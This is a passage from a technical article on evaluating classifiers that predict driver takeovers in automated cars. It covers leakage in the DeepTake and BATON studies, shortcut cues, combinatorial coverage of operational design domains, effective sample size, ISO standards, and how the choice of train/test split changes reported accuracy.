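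The timestamps of the steering-wheel angles need to be checked, because some readings may come from after the takeover. The word "manual" in the feature's name suggests that the driver was turning the wheel, but it doesn't show when. If some readings did come from after the takeover, the network's input would partly record the response it was supposed to predict. DeepTake used no data from after the takeover request, which would exclude such readings if Safe-SCAD applied the same rule. Even so, DeepTake's own steering angles range from −180° to 114°, and half a turn of the wheel is a lot for a car following another along a highway, possibly because the driver was still steering after an earlier event.

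Another reason to suspect fixation sequence is that it is probably a running count from the start of the recording. DeepTake lists its range as 1 to 2,500, but people fixate only a few times per second, so a 10-second window holds a few dozen fixations. At that pace, a running count would reach 2,500 in roughly 15 minutes, about the length of one of DeepTake's three sessions. A network could then use the count as a clock to estimate how practised or tired the driver was. A car could keep the same count, so this isn't leakage, but the count would mean something different on a two-hour journey.

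### Removing inputs and retraining

A more direct approach is to remove a suspect input, retrain the classifier and compare the scores. Without retraining, a network that has always received a steering angle may behave erratically when the angle is blank, and part of the lost accuracy would then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

The result depends heavily on the test data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set. In the two-cue example, that reverses the conclusion:

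| Classifier | Accuracy in the training scenarios | Accuracy where the shortcut is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 95% | 50% |
| Shortcut removed | 80% | 80% |
| Genuine cue removed | 95% | 50% |

In the training scenarios, the genuine cue appears worthless and the shortcut indispensable. Only the last column shows that removing the shortcut helps.

Retraining also produces a different classifier, which may find a substitute for the missing input. If speed and throttle angle carry nearly the same information, deleting either one changes little, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the original network used neither. Deleting related inputs as a group avoids this. Safe-SCAD also measured accuracy after dropping features, but this kind of test cannot show whether the steering angle was recorded too late. A fall in accuracy would show that the angle is informative, but an angle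 recorded too late would be informative too.

### Changing one cue at a time

An auditor can test the existing classifier without modifying it by changing one input and holding the rest fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying once the user has defined exactly what they want to know. For a takeover classifier, the auditor might change the activity in each driver's record from "reading" to "conversation" and count how often the classifier's output changes.

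When both cues in the two-cue classifier point to "will respond", the predicted probability of that answer is nearly 99%. Reversing the genuine cue lowers the probability to 82%, which leaves the answer unchanged, while reversing the shortcut lowers it to 18% and changes the answer. The auditor can therefore tell, without relying on an attribution formula, that the shortcut decides the outcome.

A common variant, permutation importance, shuffles one input across all the examples and measures how much accuracy drops. Rafael, Kuo and colleagues (2025) used it alongside SHAP in a simulator study of takeover performance in 33 drivers. Because the result is an average over all examples, it can hide a cue that matters greatly for a few drivers.

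In images, cues are regions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search for them by removing regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most shifts the prediction from the correct class towards a chosen competing class. For instance, a classifier that recognises a swan by its head alone might switch to another bird once the head is hidden, although the neck and wings are still visible. A black rectangle in place of the region would add a new visual feature, so the team fills the gap with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured versions of the image.

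Testing a classifier by changing a single cue has limits. The altered driver may be impossible, such as one in conversation whose gaze never leaves the tablet, and the classifier's output for such a driver is weak evidence of how it classifies real ones. The test can also miss a cue if the classifier can rely on another in its place, since changing either one alone may have no effect. It measures how much the classifier depends on a cue, but not whether the cue is a good one.

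### What happens when BATON hides the driver's actions

BATON shows how much a removal experiment can change the meaning of a good score. It contains 204.9 hours of driving from 173 drivers, a few of whom supplied much of the total. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and the driver, and also recorded the car's internal signals, radar and location. The experiments use a fixed subset of 162.1 hours containing 1,793 takeovers, defined as moments when the assistance switched from on to off. In 92.5% of these, the driver had taken a detectable action within the previous three seconds, so most were takeovers the driver chose to make rather than responses to a request.

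The classifier receives five seconds of data and predicts whether a takeover will happen in the next three seconds. Takeovers are rare, so Wang and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of takeovers caught). A perfect classifier scores 1, and one with no information scores the base rate, the share of test cases that are followed by a takeover.

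They trained the same kind of model, a large set of decision trees called XGBoost, on three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | AUPRC | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 0.520 | 0.120 |
| Without four signals from the assistance system | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| Also without six pedal and steering signals, and with positive windows ending at least 1 second before the driver acts | 0.056 | 0.035 |

The first four signals removed include the two flags that define whether the assistance is on, and so define the label. To check for leaks among the remaining signals, the team scored each one separately. The highest-scoring signal reached 0.247, compared with 0.332 for a removed flag, and a simple model could not reconstruct the label from the remaining signals. Removing the same four signals had a larger effect on BATON's opposite task, predicting when a driver will switch the assistance on, where AUPRC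 fell from 0.360 to 0.222 with a base rate of 0.148.

The large fall for takeovers came when the team hid the driver's actions. A driver takes over by braking, accelerating or steering, and the sensors can register this before the assistance switches off. A window that ends half a second before that may therefore already show a foot on the brake. A model that raises an alarm then is detecting a takeover already in progress. This could still be useful, for example to smooth the transfer of control, but it gives the car no advance warning of the driver's actions.

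Recognition varied widely by type of takeover. With each takeover counted once, rather than every window scored, AUPRC was 0.72 when the driver switched off only the steering assistance, but 0.05 when steering and speed assistance went off together and the driver suddenly had to control both.

### Allowing for the different base rates

The scores of 0.478 and 0.056 are not directly comparable, because excluding late windows also cut the positive cases in the test set from 217 takeovers to 92. With fewer positives among the same negatives, precision falls even if the model separates the two just as well.

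A rough way to correct for the base rate is to treat each AUPRC as the precision at a single threshold. At a base rate of 0.120, a precision of 0.478 means that the odds of an alarm being correct are 6.7 times the base-rate odds. At a base rate of 0.035, the same ratio would give a precision of about 0.20. The change in base rate could explain a fall from 0.478 to around 0.20, but not to 0.056, where the odds are only 1.6 times the base-rate odds. A cleaner comparison would remove positive cases from the easier test until both tests had the same base rate, then recompute the AUPRC.

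The last step also made two changes at once, hiding the pedal and steering signals and ending the windows earlier, so the reported scores do not separate their effects. Two more runs could separate them, one that hides the signals but keeps the late windows and one that shows the signals but ends the windows early. The conclusion about recognition does not depend on how much each change contributed, because both remove evidence of the same action.

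### Were the models too weak?

A low score could also mean that the models missed a real pattern. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Models of the same type, given the same inputs, did well at recognition but scored near the base rate for anticipation. Adding measurements of the driver's posture from the cabin camera raised recognition from 0.479 to 0.514, but anticipation only from 0.056 to 0.070. Features from a large pretrained video model greatly improved predictions of when drivers would switch the assistance on, but did not improve anticipation.

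Longer histories of 30 or 60 seconds gave at most 0.068. The team then trained a larger network to imitate a "teacher" model that had access to the driver's actions during training. The larger network also reached 0.070, although the same approach gave 0.367 for recognition.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When each takeover counts once, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.315 to 0.441 for recognition and 0.019 to 0.041 for anticipation. In the anticipation test on 160 takeovers from a second group of drivers, the models scored 0.075 to 0.102, against a base rate of 0.039. Those scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team had used the same drivers to choose the models' settings. Still, the best score is more than twice the base rate, so the inputs may contain a weak signal.

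These checks make it unlikely that the model lacks capacity, but they do not rule out that it has too few examples. The team reports that the rule on early windows keeps about 40% of takeovers, which leaves roughly 500 for training. Success at recognition doesn't show that 500 examples are enough for anticipation, where any pattern is likely to be fainter and vary more between drivers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the recorded signals contain little advance information, and suggest that gaze or physiological measurements are the most plausible remedy. BATON includes camera-based estimates of attention and eye state, but no data from eye-tracking glasses or a pulse sensor. DeepTake used both, but it predicted responses to takeover requests, so its scores don't show that those sensors would help predict unprompted takeovers.

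## Measuring which scenarios the data covers

Changing or removing inputs shows which cues a classifier uses, but not whether those cues still work in other conditions. An assessor therefore also needs to know how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover and how many independent drivers and events they include.

### Turning an operational design domain into conditions and values

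An operational design domain usually starts as a description in words, such as "motorways in daylight, without snow". To measure coverage, the assessor splits this description into conditions and gives each one a short list of values. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply a vocabulary. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) suggests describing the domain according to ISO 34503 and taking the matching scenario tags from ISO 34504.

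These vocabularies mostly describe the world outside the car. Forneris (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Automated Driving*, summarises a common model with six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. None of the layers describes the person in the driver's seat, so a takeover classifier needs at least one more condition. Here is an illustrative list:

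| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Road | motorway, rural highway, urban main road, residential street | 4 |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Traffic | light, moderate, heavy | 3 |
| Hazard | stationary vehicle, vehicle cutting in, roadworks, missing lane markings, animal | 5 |
| Driver activity | conversation, phone, reading, arithmetic | 4 |

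Measured quantities such as traffic density need cut-offs, and the choice of cut-offs affects the measured coverage. If traffic density had only two values, "some" and "none", one busy drive and one empty drive would cover it completely.

### Counting combinations and pairs

Full-combination coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur in the data. The list above allows 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,880 combinations. A study that varies only the hazard covers five of them, or 0.2%.

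Hardly any study could fill 2,880 cells, and software testers have long faced the same problem. They found that most software faults depend on only two, three or four settings at once, so they count smaller combinations. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply this measure to training data. For combinations of *t* values, the coverage of a dataset *D* is

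coverage_t(*D*) = (combinations of *t* values that occur in *D*) / (all valid combinations of *t* values)

With *t* = 2 this is pairwise coverage, where a pair is two values from different conditions, such as "night and rain" or "night and phone". Multiplying the numbers of values for every two conditions and adding the 15 products gives 219 possible pairs. The study that varies only the hazard covers 35 of them (16%). Each of its five hazards occurs with the single setting of each of the other five conditions, which gives 25 pairs, and those five settings form another 10 pairs among themselves.

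DeepTake varied the driver's activity as well as the hazard, on a sunny rural highway that never changed. If every activity occurred with every hazard, its coverage on this list would be that in the last column:

| Size of combination | Total | Only the hazard varies | Hazard and activity vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 23 | 10 (43%) | 13 (57%) |
| Pairs | 219 | 35 (16%) | 62 (28%) |
| Triples | 1,105 | 60 (5%) | 138 (12%) |
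| All six | 2,880 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to cover all 219 pairs. Each scenario corresponds to one choice of two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 4, and its six conditions take the values numbered *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, each replaced by its remainder after division by 5. Any two of these remainders determine *a* and *b*, so for any two conditions, every pair of numbers appears exactly once. If a condition has fewer than five values, the surplus numbers reuse one of them. Covering every pair takes at least 20 scenarios, because hazard and weather alone form 20 pairs. Each DeepTake driver went through 45 events, so a simulator study of the same length would have room for all 25.

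Full pairwise coverage still leaves larger combinations untested. The 25 scenarios contain at most 500 of the 1,105 triples, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when a driver is reading at night and another car cuts in. Real test suites also cover a smaller share of larger combinations. NIST, the US standards institute, lists one for a spacecraft component that covered 96% of pairs, 82% of four-way combinations and 47% of six-way combinations.

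A developer can also raise coverage by narrowing the operational design domain. If the system offers automation only on dry rural highways in daylight and light traffic, the list shrinks to 20 combinations of hazard and activity, and a study like DeepTake could cover them all. This is legitimate as long as the car enforces the limits.

A single occurrence of a combination is often enough to expose a fault in ordinary software, which fails the same way each time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a machine learning model instead learns from repeated examples, so a single one may barely affect it. De Gelder and colleagues therefore set a required count *n*. A combination that occurs *N* times contributes min(*n*, *N*)/*n* to the average, so with *n* = 20, a combination recorded five times counts as a quarter covered. Even if each of DeepTake's 765 events fell in a different combination,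 73% of the 2,880 combinations would be empty.

### Two million rows from 17 drivers

Counting recordings also requires deciding what counts as one. DeepTake's roughly 2 million rows come from 765 events, 17 drivers and 5 situations, and rows from the same event are nearly identical. Events from the same driver are also similar, because a driver who reacts slowly to one alarm will probably react slowly to the next.

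The choice changes how much a good test result proves. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on *n* independent cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a perfect run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Unit treated as independent | *n* | Upper limit after zero failures |
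|---|---|---|
| Row | 1,958,400 | 0.00015% of rows |
| Event | 765 | 0.4% of events |
| Driver | 17 | 16% of drivers |
| Situation | 5 | 45% of situations |

These limits assume a test with no errors, but DeepTake did make errors. The figure for rows is meaningless because the rows are far from independent. The figure for drivers, unlike the figure for events, limits the share of people for whom the classifier fails. Even after a perfect test on 17 drivers, it could still fail for about one driver in six.

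Even these limits assume random sampling. DeepTake's drivers were 18 to 30 years old and were recruited through a university, so the 16% applies to similar people, not to 70-year-old drivers. The researchers chose the five situations themselves, so the 45% is little more than a warning that five is a small number.

The events are neither fully independent nor mere copies of one another. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size,

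*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of events per driver and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two events from the same driver. With *m* = 45 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 765 events are worth about 142 independent ones, and the limit on the error rate rises from 0.4% to about 2.1%. If *r* were 1, they would be worth 17.

Recording more events per driver does not lower the upper limit on the share of drivers for whom the classifier fails. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a perfect result on 59 drivers, and lowering it to 1% requires a perfect result on 299. BATON is far larger than DeepTake, but its main test set contains 20 drivers, so a perfect score there would still leave a limit of 14%.

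### How uneven real datasets are

Recordings of everyday driving contain more variety than simulator recordings do, but a few people and conditions tend to dominate them. Wang and colleagues report that in the 162.1-hour BATON benchmark, the top 5 of 150 drivers supply 31.3% of the hours and the top 20 supply 60.1%. The largest contributor drove 22.7 hours, while the median driver drove 0.41 hours (about 25 minutes).

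A standard way to summarise such skew is to square each driver's share of the hours, sum the squares and take the reciprocal. If 150 drivers contributed equally, the result would be 150. BATON's published figures imply a result of at most about 30.

The technology is even less varied. In 96% of all transitions between manual and assisted driving, the assistance combines openpilot, an open-source program that steers, with the car's own adaptive cruise control, which manages the speed. Factory-fitted assistance alone accounts for under 4%. Wang and colleagues note that this keeps the meaning of the labels consistent, but it leaves little evidence about how drivers behave with other systems.

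BATON has no labels for weather, region or demographics, so an assessor cannot measure how well it covers them. The team could estimate the time of day for only 57.9 hours, of which 58% fell at night. Rain may well occur in the recordings, but an assessor cannot tell whether a classifier fails in rain until somebody labels it.

A related dataset, ADAS-TO, does label its scenarios. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes its 16,446 clips, each 20 seconds long, of takeovers by 364 drivers. Rules based on the car's signals generated initial labels, and reviewers checked labels against the video.

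| Scenario at takeover | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued lane keeping or car following | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25.5% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 18.8% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 15.7% |
| Atypical | 254 | 1.5% |

In 60% of the clips, then, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a traffic control. These clips provide little evidence of how a driver responds to a sudden hazard. Wang and Zhou also had reviewers examine 749 clips with extreme measurements, such as a very short time to collision. Of these, 323 showed the car closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead, 82 a sudden cut-in and 14 a bump or other road disturbance. A dataset of 16,446 takeovers can therefore contain only a few dozen examples of the scenario being studied.

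The labels are uncertain. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals for 79.4% of the clips. Labelling errors distort counts of rare scenarios the most. If reviewers wrongly marked 5% of the lane-keeping clips as atypical, those 316 clips would outnumber the whole atypical group.

Another way to judge a dataset is by how closely its mix of scenarios matches the driving a system will do. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each scenario's share of the data and its share of the driving. If scenarios are classed only as day or night, and night makes up 20% of the driving but 58% of the data, the distance is 0.38. Since nobody knows the true shares exactly,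 the method produces a range of distances.

Safety work sometimes needs a dataset that over-represents rare conditions. If fog makes up 1% of driving, a perfectly representative set of 765 events contains about eight in fog, too few to estimate an error rate there. It is better to record extra events in fog and give them less weight when calculating the overall average.

### Whether coverage predicts performance

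Coverage would be more useful if it also predicted where a classifier will fail. To test whether it does, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, then tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four conditions: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region on a map made by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images. An image counted as covered if each of the six possible pairs of its four values also occurred together in at least one of the upright digits.

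| Rotation | Share of images not covered | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 32% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on uncovered images, so coverage did pick out harder cases. But accuracy on covered images also fell from 96% to 21%, so an assessor who treated "covered" as "safe" would have been badly wrong about the 90-degree images.

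The result also depended on which conditions were listed. The map region was the only one of the four that changed much with rotation, and when the team left it out, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. Another condition was the correct digit, which is known during testing but not when the classifier is in use.

The same experiment also compared whole datasets by measuring the share of pairs in one that are missing from the other. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues first proposed this measure in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. The obvious version, the share of pairs in the new data that never occurred in training, stayed between 5% and 10% at all rotations while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse, the share of training pairs missing from the new data, rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell.

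*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) applied the reverse measure to six public datasets, including measurements of wine, rice and breast tumours. In nearly every case, the measure differed between the examples a classifier got right and those it got wrong. The size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Transforming the features first to move the classes further apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it about the same in 5 and reduced it in 3.

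Some of that difference probably comes from the sizes of the sets being compared. A small set of examples contains fewer pairs than a large one, and an accurate classifier makes few errors, so the measure would differ between right and wrong answers even if the errors fell at random. Consistent with this, the only classifier that showed almost no difference had 48% accuracy, so its right and wrong answers formed sets of nearly equal size.

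Evidence from driving is weaker still. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained a program to plan a car's path on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each moment by nine patterns, such as "approaching an intersection" or "vehicle ahead", and counted how often the same set of patterns occurred in the Singapore data. They then combined the count with an estimate of the scene's complexity:

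competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

The planner's errors were smaller where competence was higher, but the correlations were only −0.087 to −0.103, so competence explains at most about 1% of the variation in errors. Among scenes with low competence, the share of large misses rose as competence increased. One reason is that an unfamiliar scene can be easy. In one low-competence scene, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay put behind a stationary vehicle. Because the competence score mixes coverage with complexity, the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage.

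Collecting more data doesn't reliably fix an uneven dataset. In a pilot study on one public dataset, Lanus, Lee and colleagues varied how often combinations of values occurred in the training data. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more uneven, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Feature-importance scores did not predict which imbalances would matter.

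None of these experiments used takeover data. They support using coverage to find gaps and choose harder test cases, but not converting a coverage percentage into an expected accuracy. For a takeover classifier, the 16% figure is useful in practice for the list of 184 missing pairs behind it.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Forneris contrasts it with ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. If a takeover classifier fails at night because its training data came from sunny days, the failure falls under ISO 21448. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and give evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

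ISO 34502 (2022) describes a scenario-based process for evaluating the safety of automated driving on limited-access highways. Developers systematically derive critical scenarios from things that can disturb perception, traffic or vehicle control, then test the system in those that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The standard does not cover misuse or the human-machine interface. It helps with the road, weather and traffic rows of a coverage list, but developers have to find the relevant driver states elsewhere.

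ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, treats a dataset as an engineered component with its own life cycle. Developers write requirements for the data, analyse how gaps or errors in it could lead to unsafe outputs, check the data against the requirements and maintain it after release.

None of these documents sets a minimum number of drivers or a required coverage percentage. Developers have to choose and defend these targets, and the calculations above show what claims a given target can support.

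### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage of a list does not measure what the list leaves out. The six conditions above do not include a sleeping driver, for example, so a dataset could cover all 2,880 combinations without containing one.

Data can fully cover a professionally designed list of scenarios even when the list is incomplete. De Gelder and colleagues applied ten scenario categories and 18 tags to HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so the data scored 100% at *n* = 10. But the tags described only the type, position and movement of vehicles, not weather or light, and about 25% of the recorded time belonged to none of the ten categories.

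That reverse check partly answers the objection, because it finds material that the list doesn't describe. In HighD, the unexplained time was driving with no relevant vehicle nearby, and adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. This also shows how easily a broad category can satisfy the measure. Braat and colleagues found 1,618 scenes in Boston and 5,457 in Singapore that matched none of their nine patterns, including one scene that appeared to be in a car park.

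A reverse check cannot help when a category is too coarse. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted driving clips by the car's acceleration, its turning and the kinds of road user nearby, which gave 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 cells. They used the cells with few clips to decide which clips to add to their training data. But they found that a detour around roadworks, a school bus letting children off and an ambulance ahead could all fall in the same cell. They therefore had a vision-language model describe each clip in 27 fields, including tags based on ISO 34504, a free-text summary and a difficulty rating. They also compared clips by their distance in a neural network's internal representation, which requires no named categories. Both methods bring unusual situations to a reviewer's attention, but only if someone has recorded them.

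Statistics can put an upper limit on how common unrecorded scenarios are. The chance that *n* independent scenarios all miss a category with frequency *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression as for a perfect test run, so about 3,000 scenarios are enough to include a given one-in-a-thousand category with 95% confidence. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a stricter version, based on the number of draws needed to collect every known category plus one new one.

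This argument requires random, independent samples of real driving. Scenarios from the same journey or driver are correlated, which lowers the effective *n*. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* lists such correlations as a problem its method does not yet handle. The formula does not apply to staged studies such as DeepTake, because the researchers chose the scenarios, and more drives through the same five situations would not add new ones to the data.

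## Testing on drivers, vehicles and scenarios absent from training

A coverage count shows which conditions a dataset lacks, but not how well a classifier will perform in them. To estimate that, developers keep part of the data out of training and test on it. The score depends heavily on which part they keep out, so a takeover classifier can look nearly perfect on one split and mediocre on another.

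### What each split measures

The table lists the usual choices, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Kept out of training | What the score estimates | What training and test data still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | How well the classifier fills gaps in events it has already seen | Event, driver, car, scenario |
| Whole events | Further events with the same drivers | Driver, car, scenario types |
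| Drivers | New people in the same study | Scenario types, sensors, often the car |
| Vehicles | New car models | Scenario types, sensors, labelling rules |
| Scenario types | A hazard or condition nobody recorded | Sensors, labelling rules, often the drivers |
| Datasets | Another team's people, sensors and labels | The task |
| Everything recorded on the road | Use in real cars after training in a simulator | The task, and whatever the researchers matched on purpose |

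Randomly splitting takeover data by row is a nearly worthless test of generalisation. DeepTake has 2,560 rows per event, and every row in an event has the same label. If 70% of the rows are randomly assigned to training, a test row has a 91% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. A program that copied the label of the most similar training row would score close to 100%, even if nothing in the measurements predicted how drivers respond.

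Splitting by event removes those near-copies, but the inputs can still identify drivers who appear in both training and test data. Suppose half of all drivers respond to 90% of requests and the other half to 30%. A classifier that identifies each driver can predict "will respond" for the first half and "will not" for the second, and be right 80% of the time. For a driver absent from training, it can only predict the more common outcome, which is right 60% of the time. DeepTake's inputs include gender and answers to a stress questionnaire, which would help a network tell 17 people apart.

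The choice of split depends on what the developer wants to claim. The 80% figure applies to a car that learns from its regular driver and then serves the same driver. For such a car, the test should use drives recorded after the training drives, because a random split would let the classifier train on events later than those it is tested on.

Data preparation can also leak information between the training and test sets. If a developer uses SMOTE to interpolate between examples before splitting the data, some training examples will be blends of test examples. The safe order is to split first and then apply such steps only to the training set.

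### Two takeover studies with unclear splits

For DeepTake, Pakdamanian and colleagues describe both a random division of the labelled data into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and the cross-validation by driver mentioned earlier. They do not make clear how the two relate or whether the random division was by row, event or driver. They list SMOTE after the division in their account of training, but do not state that the synthetic examples went only into the training part.

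The headline accuracy of 96% is a fair estimate for similar young people in the same five situations if the classifier was tested on new drivers. If the test data came from a random division of rows, the figure is almost no guide to how well the classifier would work on new drivers.

A larger study in real cars has a similar gap. *Take-over Time Prediction for Autonomous Driving in the Real-World* (Rangesh, Deo and colleagues, 2021) predicts how long a driver will need to get eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals. Its data come from 1,375 takeovers by 89 people, who drove a Tesla on a set stretch of road under controlled traffic conditions and did distracting tasks until an alarm signalled them to take over.

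One study of drivers' takeover times created more training data by moving the alarm slightly later in each recorded event and shortening the remaining times to match, which turned the raw events into 47,461 samples. It did this only in the training part, so no test event had altered copies in training. Its best model's average error in takeover time was 0.79 seconds on the validation data, which was used to compare models, and 0.91 seconds on the test data. But the paper does not say whether the same driver could appear in both training and test data.

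Drivers who sat with their eyes closed took over quickly because they were only pretending to be asleep. A classifier trained on their data could predict that a sleeping driver will respond fast. Even a perfect split between training and test data would not have exposed this problem, because the prediction would score as correct on held-out data from the same study.

### New drivers, new models and later drives in BATON

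Wang and colleagues compared several splits of the BATON data using the same kinds of classifier. The table gives AUPRC for their tree-based model, first with statistics of the driving signals alone and then with the driver's posture added.

| Test data | Switching assistance on | With posture | Recognising a takeover | With posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drivers | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.479 | 0.514 |
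| New vehicle models | 0.360 | 0.434 | 0.443 | 0.452 |
| Later drives by known drivers | 0.454 | 0.465 | 0.532 | 0.567 |

A classifier that predicts whether a driver will switch the assistance on scores nearly twice as high when its training data include that driver's earlier drives. Switching on is largely a matter of habit. One person does it as soon as the car joins a motorway, and another waits for the traffic to settle. The classifier can learn this habit from the earlier drives, and may also benefit if the same car travels the same roads again.

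The takeover classifier scores only about 0.05 higher when the driver appears in its training data. The input experiment showed that it relies mostly on the driver's pedal and steering movements, and braking looks much the same from one driver to another. The tree-based model did slightly worse on new vehicle models than on new drivers. This may be because pedal and steering signals differ between vehicle models, but a neural network given the same kind of signals scored higher on new vehicle models (0.436) than on new drivers (0.280).

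Wang and colleagues' description of their data casts doubt on their conclusion that unseen drivers are a harder test than unseen vehicles for predicting when assistance turns on. Only 4 of the 150 drivers were recorded in more than one vehicle model, so leaving a vehicle model out of training also leaves out nearly everyone who drove it. The vehicle test is mostly a test on new drivers too, so it should be at least as hard. Its higher score may just reflect which drivers ended up in the test set. The published error margins, such as ±0.003, come from repeating the training with different random seeds and do not include variation from the choice of test drivers.

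The paper also gives no base rates for the vehicle and later-drive splits, and AUPRC rises with the base rate. With the same rough odds correction as before, the share of positive cases would have to rise from 15% to about 24% to explain the higher score on new vehicle models, and to about 32% to explain the higher score on later drives. A rise to 24% is plausible, but 32% is more than double the original share, so having the driver in the training data probably does help, though how much is uncertain.

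### From the simulator to the road

Takeover researchers often train their classifiers on simulator data. In *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models from Simulated to Real Environments*, Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2023) tested such a classifier in a real car. The classifier recognises what a driver is doing from three-second video clips. The team trained it on clips of 15 people in a stationary indoor car surrounded by screens. They then filmed seven people in a car that drove itself along a test lane on a university campus, and collected 1,987 clips of matching activities.

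| Activity | Accuracy in the simulator | Accuracy in the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Driving or sitting still | 99% | 56% |
| Using a phone | 90% | 57% |
| Talking on the phone | 53% | 9% |
| Reading a magazine | 74% | 20% |
| Reading a newspaper | 98% | 55% |
| Drinking | 100% | 60% |
| Reading a book | not recorded | 69% |

The paper reports that average accuracy fell from 85.7% in the simulator test to 46.6% in the second test, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Both averages weight each activity equally, but the second includes reading a book, which was not in the simulator test. On the six activities common to both tests, average accuracy fell to 42.7%.

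Some of the errors are harmless, such as mistaking a magazine for a newspaper, but others are more serious. The classifier labelled 46% of the clips of people talking on the phone as driving or sitting still, by far the most common activity in its training data. DeepTake's designers assigned the driver's activity, so the network received it without error. A production car would have to recognise the activity first, and errors like these would feed into the takeover prediction.

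The experiment cannot separate the causes, because the people, the car, the light and the vehicle's motion all changed together. A change of camera position alone may reduce accuracy. Greer, Deo and colleagues, in *Safe Control Transitions*, estimated drivers' readiness from gaze and hand positions using a new set of cameras. Hand features had helped in earlier work, but here they made the estimates worse, possibly because the new cameras often had a poor view of the hands.

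Movement data transfers better than video in a study of a simpler decision. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether drivers approaching a traffic light would stop or go when it turned yellow. Its classifier used three seconds of speed, acceleration and distance to the stop line, plus a profile of the driver's past behaviour written by an AI model. The simulator data covered 961 approaches by 20 drivers, and the real-car data covered 172 approaches by six.

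| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random approaches in the simulator | 93.3% |
| New simulator drivers, average | 90.2% |
| New simulator drivers, worst driver | 66.0% |
| Real car, after training on all simulator data | 84.9% |
| Real car, after training on four fifths of the simulator data | 70.9% |
| New driver in the real car, after training on simulator and real data | 89.4% |

The classifier had a profile of each driver in the second and third rows, so those drivers were only partly new. Drivers without a profile would probably be harder to predict.

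The two results for training on simulator data alone are a reason not to rely on a single run. Removing a fifth of the training data cut accuracy on the road by 14 points, a much larger drop than the amount of data removed would suggest. With the smaller training set, the full system scored higher than a basic version without driver profiles on simulator data (90.2% to 84.5%) but lower on the road (70.9% to 78.5%).

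### Holding out whole datasets

A test on new drivers still uses one laboratory's equipment and one way of assigning labels. In *DrowsyDG-Phys*, Wang, Li and colleagues (a different group from the BATON team) varied both when testing a classifier that detects drowsiness from heartbeat, skin conductance and breathing. They trained on three of four simulator datasets and tested on the fourth. For comparison, they also trained on 60% of the drivers in a single dataset and tested on the other 40%.

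| Test dataset | Cause of drowsiness | Accuracy after training on the other three | Accuracy on new drivers in the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDCE | Cabin temperature and carbon dioxide | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| AdVitam | Lack of sleep | 77.6% | 90.0% |
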